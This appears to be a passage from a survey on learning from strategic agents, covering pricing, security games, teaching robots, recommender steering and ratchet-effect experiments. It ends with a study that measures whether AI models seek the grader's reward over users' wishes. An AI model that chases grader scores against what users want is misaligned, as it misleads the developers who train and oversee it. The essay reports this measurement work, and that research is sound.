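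An attacker who lies by up to ε = 0.01 can make the minimum too high by 0.01 at A, 0.02 at B or 0.04 at C. The errors are larger at B and C because extra protection there makes less difference to the attacker's gain. They stay small, and the search still works. When the search ends, the attacker is nearly indifferent between A and B. If the defender would rather face an attack on B, it lowers B's protection by slightly more than the attacker's small lies could offset.

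The full version of Clinch also covers defenders with more complicated limits, such as patrol schedules. It tests a defence at the centre of the remaining possibilities, and each attack either rules out at least a tenth of them or fixes the level of protection for some target. It then removes any protection that the attacker's choices show to be wasted.

The number of tests Clinch needs grows roughly in proportion to n, while Haghtalab and colleagues say the best earlier method needs on the order of n³. With 100 targets, that means 100 tests instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier methods solved a separate problem for each target and mostly used each response to check whether the attacker had chosen that target. Clinch solves a single problem and uses the information about which target the attacker chose.

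The comparison makes Clinch look slightly better than it is, because the n³ method finds the exact best defence and Clinch finds a close approximation. To find the exact answer, Clinch needs order n² tests, which is still far fewer. For approximate answers, no method could use many fewer tests than Clinch, since each response identifies only one of n targets and the defender has to learn up to n separate numbers.

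With batching, Clinch's regret is of order n(log T + H), apart from further logarithmic factors. For ten targets and an attacker with a horizon of 100 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 48,000 over a million rounds, with those factors included and constants left out. If the defender instead repeated each test until the delay was over, the regret would be about 190,000 by the same kind of calculation. Over a trillion rounds, the regret is still about 48,000 with batching but rises to about 760,000 with repeated tests.

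### When the learner does not know how patient the agent is

Haghtalab and colleagues deal with an unknown γ as they do in pricing, by running several copies of the search at different speeds. One copy runs a test every 2 rounds, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. Each copy keeps its own estimate of the range that contains the best defence.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the copy that tests every 128 rounds is the fastest one that waits longer than the required 70. Its range and those of all the slower copies are reliable, but the attacker may have misled the faster ones. The defender does not know which copies are reliable. It starts with the slowest copy's range and adds the others from slowest to fastest, keeping only the defences that all the ranges share. It stops when adding another copy would leave no defences.

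The reliable ranges all contain the best defence, so the defender always reaches at least the 128-round copy, and its choice lies within that copy's range whatever the faster copies add. As in pricing, this protection multiplies the learner's regret by about log T. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a learner could avoid this increase.

### Private types and hidden actions

In the attacker-defender model, the attacker has one fixed set of preferences and the defender sees its actions. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) drops both assumptions. The agent's type changes at random from round to round. The learner announces a menu that gives a lottery over its own actions for each type the agent might report. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, sees the learner's action, and then takes an action hidden from the learner. The learner observes the outcome and its own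 reward, but at the start it doesn't know either side's reward function, how common each type is, or γ.

The delay argument still works. If rewards lie between −B and B and the learner ignores a report for ℓ rounds, the agent will give up at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1−γ) in discounted reward to lie. During those rounds, the learner can repeat the same menu or use a dummy menu that treats all reports alike.

The remaining task is to learn what each type wants. Suppose a streaming service can play a thriller, a comedy or a documentary, and each night a viewer is in one of two moods. If we place thrillers at 0° on a circle, comedies at 120° and documentaries at 240°, we can represent her preferences in each mood, up to rescaling, as a direction on the circle. At 0° she likes thrillers best and the other two equally. At 60° she likes thrillers and comedies equally, and documentaries least.

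Suppose her moods are at 40° and 100°. The service offers her two lotteries. Each gives every genre a nearly equal chance but is tilted slightly in one direction. Leaving aside small lies, she picks the one whose tilt is closer to her current mood.

1. The service offers tilts of 90° and 270°. She always picks 90°, so both moods lie between 0° and 180°.
2. It offers tilts of 45° and 135°. She picks each on some nights, so one mood lies between 0° and 90° and the other between 90° and 180°.
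3. It keeps halving each range. Ten more halvings reduce a range of 90° to less than 0.1°.

With three or more types, each test offers a lottery for the range being tested and one for each side of it. If the agent ever picks the middle lottery, some type lies in that range. With more than three actions, each type's preferences involve several angles, so the learner also has to work out which angles belong to the same type. The names of the types remain arbitrary, because the agent reports only a choice from the menu.

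In Wu and colleagues' method, the learner then uses the remaining rounds to improve the menu. It considers only menus under which every type would do strictly better by being honest, even if the estimates of that type's preferences are slightly off. Among these, it picks the menu that would earn it the highest reward under the most favourable assumptions consistent with its data. The learner therefore tends to try promising menus it knows little about.

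For large enough T, the expected regret is at most C√T(log T)³, where C depends on the game and can grow exponentially with its size. The rate is close to the best possible, but the bound is of little use for relationships of ordinary length. Even if C were 1 and the learner could lose at most 1 per round, the bound would exceed the largest possible loss until T passed about 25 million.

The learner doesn't need γ as an input because its delay grows with T and eventually becomes long enough for any fixed γ, though this can take a very large number of rounds. When T is a million, the delay is 81 rounds, and the learner sets aside 531,441 rounds to learn the agent's preferences. By the earlier formula, a delay of 81 rounds is enough for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. With the same ε, γ = 0.99 requires a delay of 922 rounds, which the learner doesn't reach until T is about 10^16.

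### Making each response matter less

A learner can also discourage lies by making each response less influential, without postponing its effect. Computer scientists developed a standard called differential privacy to protect people whose data go into published statistics. A rule is η-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^η, which is a change of about 1% at η = 0.01. If the data are an agent's responses and the results are the learner's later moves, the same property limits how much the agent can gain from any one lie.

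Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, apply this to a seller who receives one bid a day. If the bid is at least the day's price, the bidder gets the good and pays that price rather than the bid. On any single day, the bidder does best by bidding their true value. But if the seller bases tomorrow's price on past bids, a bidder who is going to miss out anyway loses nothing that day by bidding even lower, and doing so can bring later prices down, eventually close to zero.

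Huang and colleagues make such lies costly by having the seller charge random test prices on a small share of days. On the other days, the seller adds random noise to each price's record and charges the price with the best result. Normally, a bid would count towards every later total, and the seller would have to add a lot of noise. The seller therefore keeps totals for blocks of days and combines them. For example, the total for the first 14 days combines the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Over a million days, each bid enters only about 20 blocks, so a little noise in each is enough.

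The privacy guarantee is not enough by itself, because it covers a change in only one place in the data, and a lie can cause changes in many. If a bidder lies today, later prices change slightly, and other bidders may respond with different bids. Huang and colleagues solve this problem by proving that the stored blocks are themselves private at the moment of the lie. Everything that happens afterwards, including how people bid, depends on the lie only through those blocks.

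As a result, bids stay close to true values and regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If γ is 0.9 and logarithmic factors are ignored, the seller needs about 100,000 rounds to reduce its average loss to the order of 0.1 per round, and 16 times as many to halve it. The method also works against perfectly patient bidders if each appears in only a few rounds and can't see the results of the other rounds. The number of appearances then replaces the discounted horizon.

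A small modification makes exact honesty worthwhile. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, have the learner run a check with probability λ in each round and follow a private learning rule otherwise. In a check, any lie costs the agent at least β on average. Let L be the agent's discounted horizon or the number of rounds in which it appears, whichever is smaller. If the others are honest, honesty is the agent's best plan whenever

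λβ ≥ 4ηL,

so that the expected penalty outweighs anything the lie could gain later. The proof works backwards. In the last round there is no future to influence, so the agent is honest. In the round before, it knows that everyone will be honest in the last round whatever it does now, and so on back to the start.

Suppose a buyer reports her value in steps of 0.1. In a check, the seller draws a price at random between 0 and 1. If she reports 0.7 when her value is 0.8, she misses a good deal whenever the price falls between the two, which costs her 0.005 per check on average. With checks in 10% of rounds and L = 10, the condition requires η to be at most 0.0000125, so one report can change the chance of any later price by only about 0.001%. If she could report any number, tiny lies would cost her almost nothing, which is why Huh and Kandasamy assume a list of separate types.

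The check can work without money. For example, a government might decide each day where to send two mobile clinics, based on where residents say they are. As a check, it could place the clinics at random and let each resident use only the one nearer to the location they reported.

The regret of Huh and Kandasamy's method is of order √(LT), ignoring factors that depend on the penalty and the number of options. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and L = 1,000, this is about 32,000, while the delay method for pricing to a buyer with random values gives about 2,000. These figures are not directly comparable, because Huh and Kandasamy allow types to change in any way from round to round, a case that Haghtalab and colleagues could not solve for pricing. We don't yet know whether privacy or delay works better in general.

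### Patient agents and doubtful promises

None of these methods can make a very patient agent easy to learn from. Amin and colleagues' lower bound applies to every pricing rule. Huh and Kandasamy prove a larger lower bound, a quarter of the buyer's discounted horizon, for rules that always make honesty her best plan. If an agent cares only about its long-run average payoff, no finite delay is long enough to make honesty worthwhile.

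More frequent contact does not solve this, because an agent that cares about the next year discounts less between days than between weeks. Suppose a customer's discounted horizon is a year. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of 445 weeks if she buys weekly and 3,835 days if she buys daily, or roughly nine to ten years. The delay is always several times as long as the period the agent cares about, so the method suits agents that are likely to leave soon or that badly want something today.

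The agent must also believe that the learner will wait, even though the learner would often gain by using a response as soon as it arrives. With γ = 0.9, even a slight doubt matters. A delay of 70 rounds limits the agent's gain from a lie to about 0.006. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the learner will instead use the response in the next round, the limit rises to about 0.096, roughly 15 times as much.

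Haghtalab and colleagues describe the delay as a screen run by a third party, which receives the agent's responses and passes them to the learner late. The third party is only conceptual in their paper, but a real one could make the learner's promise to delay easier to believe. Privacy methods need a similar assurance, since the agent has to trust that the learner adds the noise and doesn't look at the original responses.

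### A good policy without the full utility function

Even when agents respond almost honestly, the learner may stop well before it knows everything they want. In the example with three targets, the defender ends up protecting A two thirds of the time, B one third and C not at all. If it knows that a failed attack gains the attacker nothing, it can work out that B is worth half as much to the attacker as A. It learns only that C is worth at most a third as much as A. The defence would be the same whether C were worth nothing or 0.3, so the defender has no reason to find out which.

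The defence that Clinch finds would also remain optimal if the defender's losses at the targets changed, except for the final small adjustment that decides which target the attacker picks. But if someone built a new target, the defender would have to start learning again, and if C became harder to protect than A or B, C's unknown value might matter.

Wu and colleagues' learner needs to know more, because a menu has to appeal to each type separately. It learns how each type compares the learner's actions, up to rescaling, assuming the agent will follow each one with its own best hidden action. It does not learn how the agent values those hidden actions, so if it later banned one of them, these comparisons could change and the learner could not tell how from its records.

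## What changes when the agent wants to be understood?

Delays and privacy methods work by giving the agent less reason to influence the learner. This is a drawback if the agent would have used its influence to help the learner. A person training a household robot wants it to learn what she likes, and a viewer wants her streaming service to find films she will enjoy. Such an agent may depart from its best response so that the learner serves it better.

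### Why teaching beats acting well alone

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward that someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Most methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced this assumption with a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, the person and the robot both receive the reward

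R(s, h, r; θ),

where s is the current situation, h and r are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only she knows θ. (The contest between a network's defender and an attacker with a secret intent is the zero-sum counterpart.) Because the two rewards are identical, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without any separate reward for either.

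In the paper's example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The table shows what happens if θ is 0.49 and the robot assumes that the person is acting as if she were alone.

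| Person makes | Reward from her items | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Reward from its items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

She gives up 0.02 by making one of each, and gains 4.1. This choice is best for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, but a person acting alone would make it only at exactly 0.5. Strictly speaking, she is manipulating the robot, as the pool shark manipulates an opponent, but the robot gains as much as she does.

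Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person steered for the first half of the time, and then the robot moved on its own from a random square. In one condition, the person collected as much reward as she could. In the paper's example, she went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. In the other, she gave up some reward to take a more informative route, which passed through both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better after the more informative routes on all three measures, including how much reward it later missed. The differences were far larger than chance would explain (F > 962, p < 0.0001).

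She taught best when the robot expected her to make some mistakes. When it expected perfect play, many reward functions predicted the same route, so she couldn't show it which one was hers.

Real people also change their behaviour to teach an observer. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people cross a grid on which each of three tile colours was either safe or took away two points. Half played only for their own points, while the others also earned whatever another person won after watching them. These teachers walked over more of the safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth across them. They returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group, yet earned about as many points. A standard algorithm built on the assumption that nobody was teaching still learned the tiles' values more accurately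 from the teachers.

### When each side reasons about the other

A robot can learn even more if it knows that the person is teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combines a pedagogic person, who considers what her actions will tell the robot, with a pragmatic robot, which interprets her actions on that basis. A literal robot would assume that she is only trying to complete the task. The pedagogic person makes Boltzmann choices, but her utility for an action h is Q(h, b; θ), the total reward the two can expect if she takes it when the robot's belief about θ is b. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to update its belief. This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret h, and its interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last step of the task, looking for a choice rule and an interpretation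 that are consistent with each other.

Suppose a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only salad needs spinach, and only soup needs puréed tomatoes, which the robot has to make. At her second turn, the person waits. A literal robot still thinks she wants salad, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it starts on the soup.

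With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would cook the right one.

| How accurately the person chooses | Ordinary person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in both the person and the robot, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from each. The calculation also assumes that the person and the robot share a convention, and there may be several. For example, if a person requests a blue or red object by pressing a blue or red button, the pair does equally well whether each button means its own colour or the other one, as long as both know which. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but nothing in the model favours it.

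### What happens when the learner misjudges the agent

A pragmatic robot can make serious mistakes with a person who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that it may walk on the pavement. Suppose it initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If the grass is allowed, a teacher always walks on it to show this, while an ordinary walker walks on it half the time.

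Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot raises its estimate to a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden, which is too cautious if the person is a teacher. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and will be wrong one time in three if the person is an ordinary walker.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mismatch is at least as harmful as the first in any game where both sides receive the same payoff. The proof compares the pairings one step at a time.

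1. A teacher does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot's behaviour is the best reply to teaching.
2. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher changed her behaviour to improve the result with that robot.
3. An ordinary person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot's behaviour is the best reply to hers.

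A teacher with a literal robot therefore does at least as well as an ordinary person with a pragmatic robot.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the tiles' values correctly slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the model of teaching fitted only 70.0% of the teachers better than the ordinary model did. In simulations, mixing the two kinds of teacher in that proportion lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the study did not identify.

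A more accurate model of people may not fix this, as a numerical example from Milli and Dragan shows when adapted to cooks. Three cooks want soup and six want salad. One soup cook and two salad cooks begin by waiting, and the rest do something that reveals their dish. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group will wait, so a robot that thinks the dishes are equally popular learns nothing from a wait. A model that wrongly predicts that two thirds of the salad cooks will wait leads the same robot to favour salad by 2 to 1 after a wait. This matches the cooks who waited, because the model's error happens to cancel the robot's mistake about how popular the dishes are.

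Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots by arguing that a person may be unable to correct a literal one. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the person wants the low shape. An ordinary person who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start at the side or on top, so when the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises the chance of the low shape only to 46% and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side, so they end up with the tall shape whatever the person does.

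A pragmatic robot reasons that anyone who wanted the tall shape could have shown this by starting with the top block, without losing any reward. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one action is enough to identify the goal whenever this kind of reasoning gives each goal its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward.

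The table shows how often each robot would build the right shape if 30% of people really wanted the low one.

| | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 65% |
| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |

These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking but also show that the ranking isn't enough to decide which robot to build. Here the pragmatic robot is better when more than one person in seven teaches. It may do worse in richer tasks like the tile grid, where people have many more ways to depart from the robot's model of teaching.

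### Steering a recommender

A user and a recommender system share only some of their interests. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model the interaction in two stages. The system commits to a policy and shows each new user some initial content. Users choose from it with their later recommendations in mind. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes the result as an equilibrium that clearly separates users with different preferences. For instance, a jazz fan who also enjoys chart hits might skip the hits because liking them doesn't distinguish her from other users. One remedy, listed in a talk summary from Caltech's Linde Institute, is to tell users that the system will not base recommendations on content that everyone likes.

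The 2023 model by Cen and colleagues shows how such behaviour can help a platform. The platform assumes that each viewer likes only horror films, only comedies, or both. It earns 1 from every click, while the viewer gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 by clicking on one she dislikes. Suppose she likes eight of the ten horror films and two of the ten comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out "only horror", and the platform shows her equal numbers of both. She then clicks on about 50 of every 100 recommendations. If she skips the two comedies she enjoys, the platform shows her horror 99% of the time, and she clicks on about 79 of every 100.

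The platform has a false belief about the user, yet both sides are better off. Cen and colleagues prove that in this model, her steering never lowers the platform's payoff as long as the platform keeps the same algorithm. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) suggests that, more generally, the two sides can help each other because the system has a lot of data about past users, while each user has a little information about her own tastes.

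The false belief misleads the platform when it changes its algorithm. Suppose it shows fewer films it considers toxic, including most of the horror films she likes. She has ignored comedies in the past, so the platform expects to lose clicks. But she might start clicking on comedies and skipping horror. Cen and colleagues construct cases where the platform expects a loss from a change that would increase its payoff. Even a tiny change to the algorithm can cause a large prediction error, because it can lead the user to switch strategies.

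They also explain why a richer set of user models can hurt the platform. A new model may match the viewer's pretence more closely than "only horror" does, but lead to recommendations she dislikes. To avoid them, she has to move even further from her natural behaviour, perhaps by skipping horror films she enjoys, and the platform loses those clicks.

Cen and colleagues recommend that platforms make steering unnecessary. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by steering it and honest users get at least some minimum payoff. The second condition matters because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hated would also give users no reason to steer. Among other things, they suggest letting users choose between algorithms.

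### How far ahead a user has to look

The horror fan controls every click, but people often spend time on things they would rather avoid. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a user who decides deliberately whether to start an item, while impulse determines how long she continues. For example, suppose a woman plays music while she works. Calm music is worth 1 to her, and songs by her favourite singer are worth only 0.8 because they distract her, but once she starts them she listens for twice as long. A service that maximises listening time will prefer to play the singer.

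Shirali makes the user the one who commits. She adopts a strategy, and the service, which has enough data to know what it is, gives its best response. The hardest case for her is when so many other people want the singer that the service plays the singer by default. Those people never refuse, so one refusal is enough to identify her. It costs her 0.8 now and brings her 1 instead of 0.8 in every later round. Refusing is worthwhile if

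γ × 1/(1−γ) > 0.8/(1−γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8 and her discounted horizon above 5 rounds. In general, the horizon has to exceed

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)),

where r is the value of each kind of music to her. If the singer were worth 0.95, she would need a horizon of more than 20 rounds. A user who looks far enough ahead pays a one-off cost to correct the service. One who doesn't keeps listening to the singer and loses a little in every round.

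A signal that takes a little effort to send makes this easier. Suppose the service adds a "not interested" button, and the effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.1. She can press the button to show who she is and still play the singer almost half the time. If she played the singer more often than that, the service would get more listening time from the singer than from calm music. Her first-round payoff is about 0.3 instead of zero, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which may be optimistic for people who struggle to control their own listening.

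Patience helped the dishonest buyer mislead the seller, but here it helps the listener correct a mistake. A learner that slows down to discourage lies therefore discourages corrections too. If the service waits D rounds before acting on a refusal, the listener's later gains are worth 0.2 × γ^D/(1−γ) to her now. At γ = 0.9, a delay of nine rounds or more makes those gains smaller than the 0.8 she gives up by refusing. The 70-round delay that keeps an equally patient buyer almost honest would leave her no reason to correct the service.

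### Telling a teacher from a deceiver

An agent that gives false responses isn't necessarily a deceiver, since the horror fan misrepresents her tastes and the platform benefits. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) finds the same pattern in simulated speakers who try to help a listener choose well. Speakers who cared only about the listener's next decision told the truth 33% of the time, and their false statements often exaggerated what mattered for that decision. Their listeners earned 1.18 on average, compared with 0.54 for the listeners of truthful speakers. But when listeners applied what they had heard to other decisions, those who had heard the exaggerating speakers earned slightly less than those who had heard truthful ones (0.49 compared with 0.54).

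A deceiver can also copy a teacher exactly. A person who wants the robot to fail can put a block at the side just as a teacher would, and the robot should then build the opposite shape. If the two respond identically to everything the learner does, the learner can't tell them apart with any amount of data, so it has to know something about what the agent stands to gain. It could rule out a deceiver who would lose more by copying a teacher than they could ever gain, but this requires a rough idea of the deceiver's payoffs and patience.

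The learner is safer if the agent can choose what to reveal but cannot give false information. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) tested a hostile teacher who always picked the least helpful example but never a false one. A learner that accounted for how teachers choose examples still learned effectively, while one that ignored this barely improved.

A buyer responds honestly when the seller commits to a fixed price, and a learner could use the same kind of promise to find out whether an agent's pretence helps or harms the learner. If the platform promised to ignore the horror fan's clicks, she would start clicking on the comedies she likes, and the platform would discover that her earlier pretence had brought it more clicks. The seller, by contrast, would discover that the buyer's refusals had cost it money. But a learner that keeps its promise can't use what it learns about the agent.

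## Do people and AI systems respond strategically to being learned from?

The buyer who refuses a good price and the horror fan who ignores comedies are invented examples. If real agents chose what they liked best each time, a learner wouldn't need delays or commitments. Observing ordinary choices can't show whether they do, because nobody knows what an agent would have chosen if no one had been learning from it. Most experiments therefore change only what agents believe about the learner and check whether their responses change.

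### Listeners who expect recommendations

Cen and colleagues built a music player for their 2024 study. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose songs at random and ignored these responses, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

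At the start, the researchers told some participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end. They told the others that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to dwell time (how long a listener stays on each song). They told a third group nothing about how the algorithm worked.

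| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips in the first 5 seconds | Average dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | about 18% shorter |
| Told about likes, compared with told nothing | 2.9 more | no clear change | no clear change |
| Told about dwell time, compared with told nothing | 3.0 fewer | no clear change | no clear change |

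People who expected recommendations hurried through the songs and rated more of them. Like the person who made one paperclip and one staple for the robot, they seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system. The increase in ratings was larger among people who often use music services, who probably have more to gain from good recommendations. They gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference).

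People's beliefs about the algorithm also affected their behaviour. Those told that it used likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it used dwell time. Average dwell time hardly changed, but someone using dwell time to steer the algorithm would linger on favourites and skip quickly past other songs, which could leave the average unchanged. Dwell times were slightly more spread out in the group told about dwell time, but the difference was not significant after Cen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

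If people adjust their clicks to get better recommendations, a hint about likes should matter most to those who expect recommendations, but the study found no sign of this. Participants who expected nothing in return may have been acting out of habit, as the researchers suggest, or doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Against the second explanation, the researchers point out that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and that the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that no instruction had mentioned. This is a good defence of the first row of the table, but a weaker one of the other two, where the instructions came close to telling people what to do.

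The clicks also can't show whether anyone misled the algorithm, since the extra likes may be honest. The participants' own accounts are better evidence. When asked whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it, about 47% of them described doing so on real platforms, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These shares are rough, because the researchers, who had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, report a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

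Some of the answers describe plainly false responses. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they love punk and wanted more of it, so the false rating of the song conveyed a real preference for the genre. Another tries to keep YouTube from learning much about them at all. They click "like" on things they dislike, and sometimes leave the room while a video plays, so that the service can't pigeonhole them.

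Strategic behavior by users complicates a standard test of new algorithms. If clicks rise after a change, a service will usually conclude that users like the change, but they may be clicking more in order to undo it.

### What TikTok users say they do

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. About 60% said they do things to influence what the app shows them. For example, 21% make sure to watch the kind of video they want more of, and 17% use likes, follows and similar feedback. Most of this behavior could be honest, although a few people said they watch videos they don't enjoy.

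The survey also included a question on whether people would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, which comes closer to measuring manipulation.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| No change, no reason given | 45 |
| No change, because the feed would become less personal | 14 |
| Would watch things they avoid being associated with | 10 |
| Would watch things they enjoy but don't want filling their feed | 9 |
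| Would explore more | 9 |
| Other | 8 |

The nine people who hold back from videos they enjoy are doing what the horror fan did with comedies. Together with those who would explore more, that makes 18 people who probably watch differently because TikTok learns from their viewing. That is far fewer than the 60% who say they influence their feed, which suggests that much of this influence comes from things people would do anyway. The survey is small, though, and most respondents were between 30 and 59, older than typical TikTok users. People may also misjudge how they would behave in a private mode that doesn't exist.

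### Is steering rare?

Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They think that people mostly pick what they like best, and that hardly anyone can work out how the whole system will react. Users who do try to influence the system will often be promoting a favourite artist or news outlet. The researchers expect more strategic behaviour from those who supply the content, such as video makers and shops.

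Some of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Suppose a listener plays a song she doesn't much like so that the service will offer better ones by the same artist. Boutilier and colleagues call this planning, and would call it strategic only if she thought the service was working against her. The Blink-182 respondent did almost exactly this. The label makes little difference to a learner, because the thumbs-up overstates how much the listener likes the song in either case.

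The rest of the claim is a forecast, and the paper offers no measurements to support it. The music experiment and the TikTok survey make "if existent at all" hard to defend, but they fit better with the view that users are mostly cooperative and use simple methods. Neither study measures how much steering distorts what a real service infers. Three or four extra ratings in five minutes could easily improve its inferences. Designers of recommender systems should therefore expect users to adjust their behaviour, but there is little evidence so far that this does the systems much harm.

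### Workers and managers who hold back

A listener and a music service share many interests. In experiments on the ratchet effect, by contrast, the agent has a clear reason to hide its ability, because doing well now leads to a harder target later.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, had people in China play a game between firms and a planner. The theory predicts pooling, which here means that productive firms produce only as much as unproductive ones. Players moved towards pooling gradually but never fully reached it. Multiplying the payments by five made them significantly more strategic at the start.

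The study also compared students with managers who had dealt with this situation at work. Some sessions described the game in terms of planners and managers, and others used neutral language. The realistic description made the managers more strategic but hardly affected the students, so experience helped most when people could recognise the problem. A model that treats every agent as strategic from the first round would be wrong about the early rounds of this game. The responses a learner collects early may be more honest than later ones.

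Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested workers whose employers could respond to high output by cutting pay or demanding more. Workers held back output substantially when there was no competition, but this ratchet effect nearly disappeared under competition, whether the market favoured firms or workers.

The earlier employment example shows why this can happen. A skilled worker refuses an offer of 4 so that her employer will offer 8 the next year. If two employers bid for her in the second year, they push the offer up towards 10, which is what the job is worth to them, whatever she has revealed about her skill. She therefore gains nothing by refusing. If several workers want the same job and she refuses it, another worker may get it. Neither case requires the employer to promise anything, so competition can partly replace the commitment that many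 learners find hard to make.

A method that removes the ratchet effect may not work if the agents can coordinate. In an experiment with a real work task, Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, found that the effect disappeared but returned once workers could communicate.

Field data are harder to interpret than laboratory data. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, uses a model to show that the tests in earlier field studies can detect a ratchet effect that isn't there. It proposes testing instead whether good results lead managers to see their next targets as more difficult. The laboratory evidence avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the rules and knows what each player could have done.

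### Finding out whom an AI system is trying to please

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer is the learner here and wants to know why the model gives good answers. The model may be trying to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both aims produce identical answers, so the developer faces the same identification problem as the seller with two buyers.

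*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two motives by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension.

If the model writes more comprehensions after being taught that the grader likes them, it may be trying to get a higher score, or it may have concluded that users must like them too, so the result alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The second kind of inference appeared in early tests. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, and reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law.

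The solution is to make the grader and the users disagree. The researchers train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for three idealised models. For comparison, the middle column gives the result of a test that changes only what the model believes about the grader.

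| Model | Changing beliefs about the grader only | Making the grader and users disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100 | 100 |
| Follows users, and assumes they agree with the grader | 100 | −100 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues instilled each belief by training the model on about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents describe what each party wants but never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

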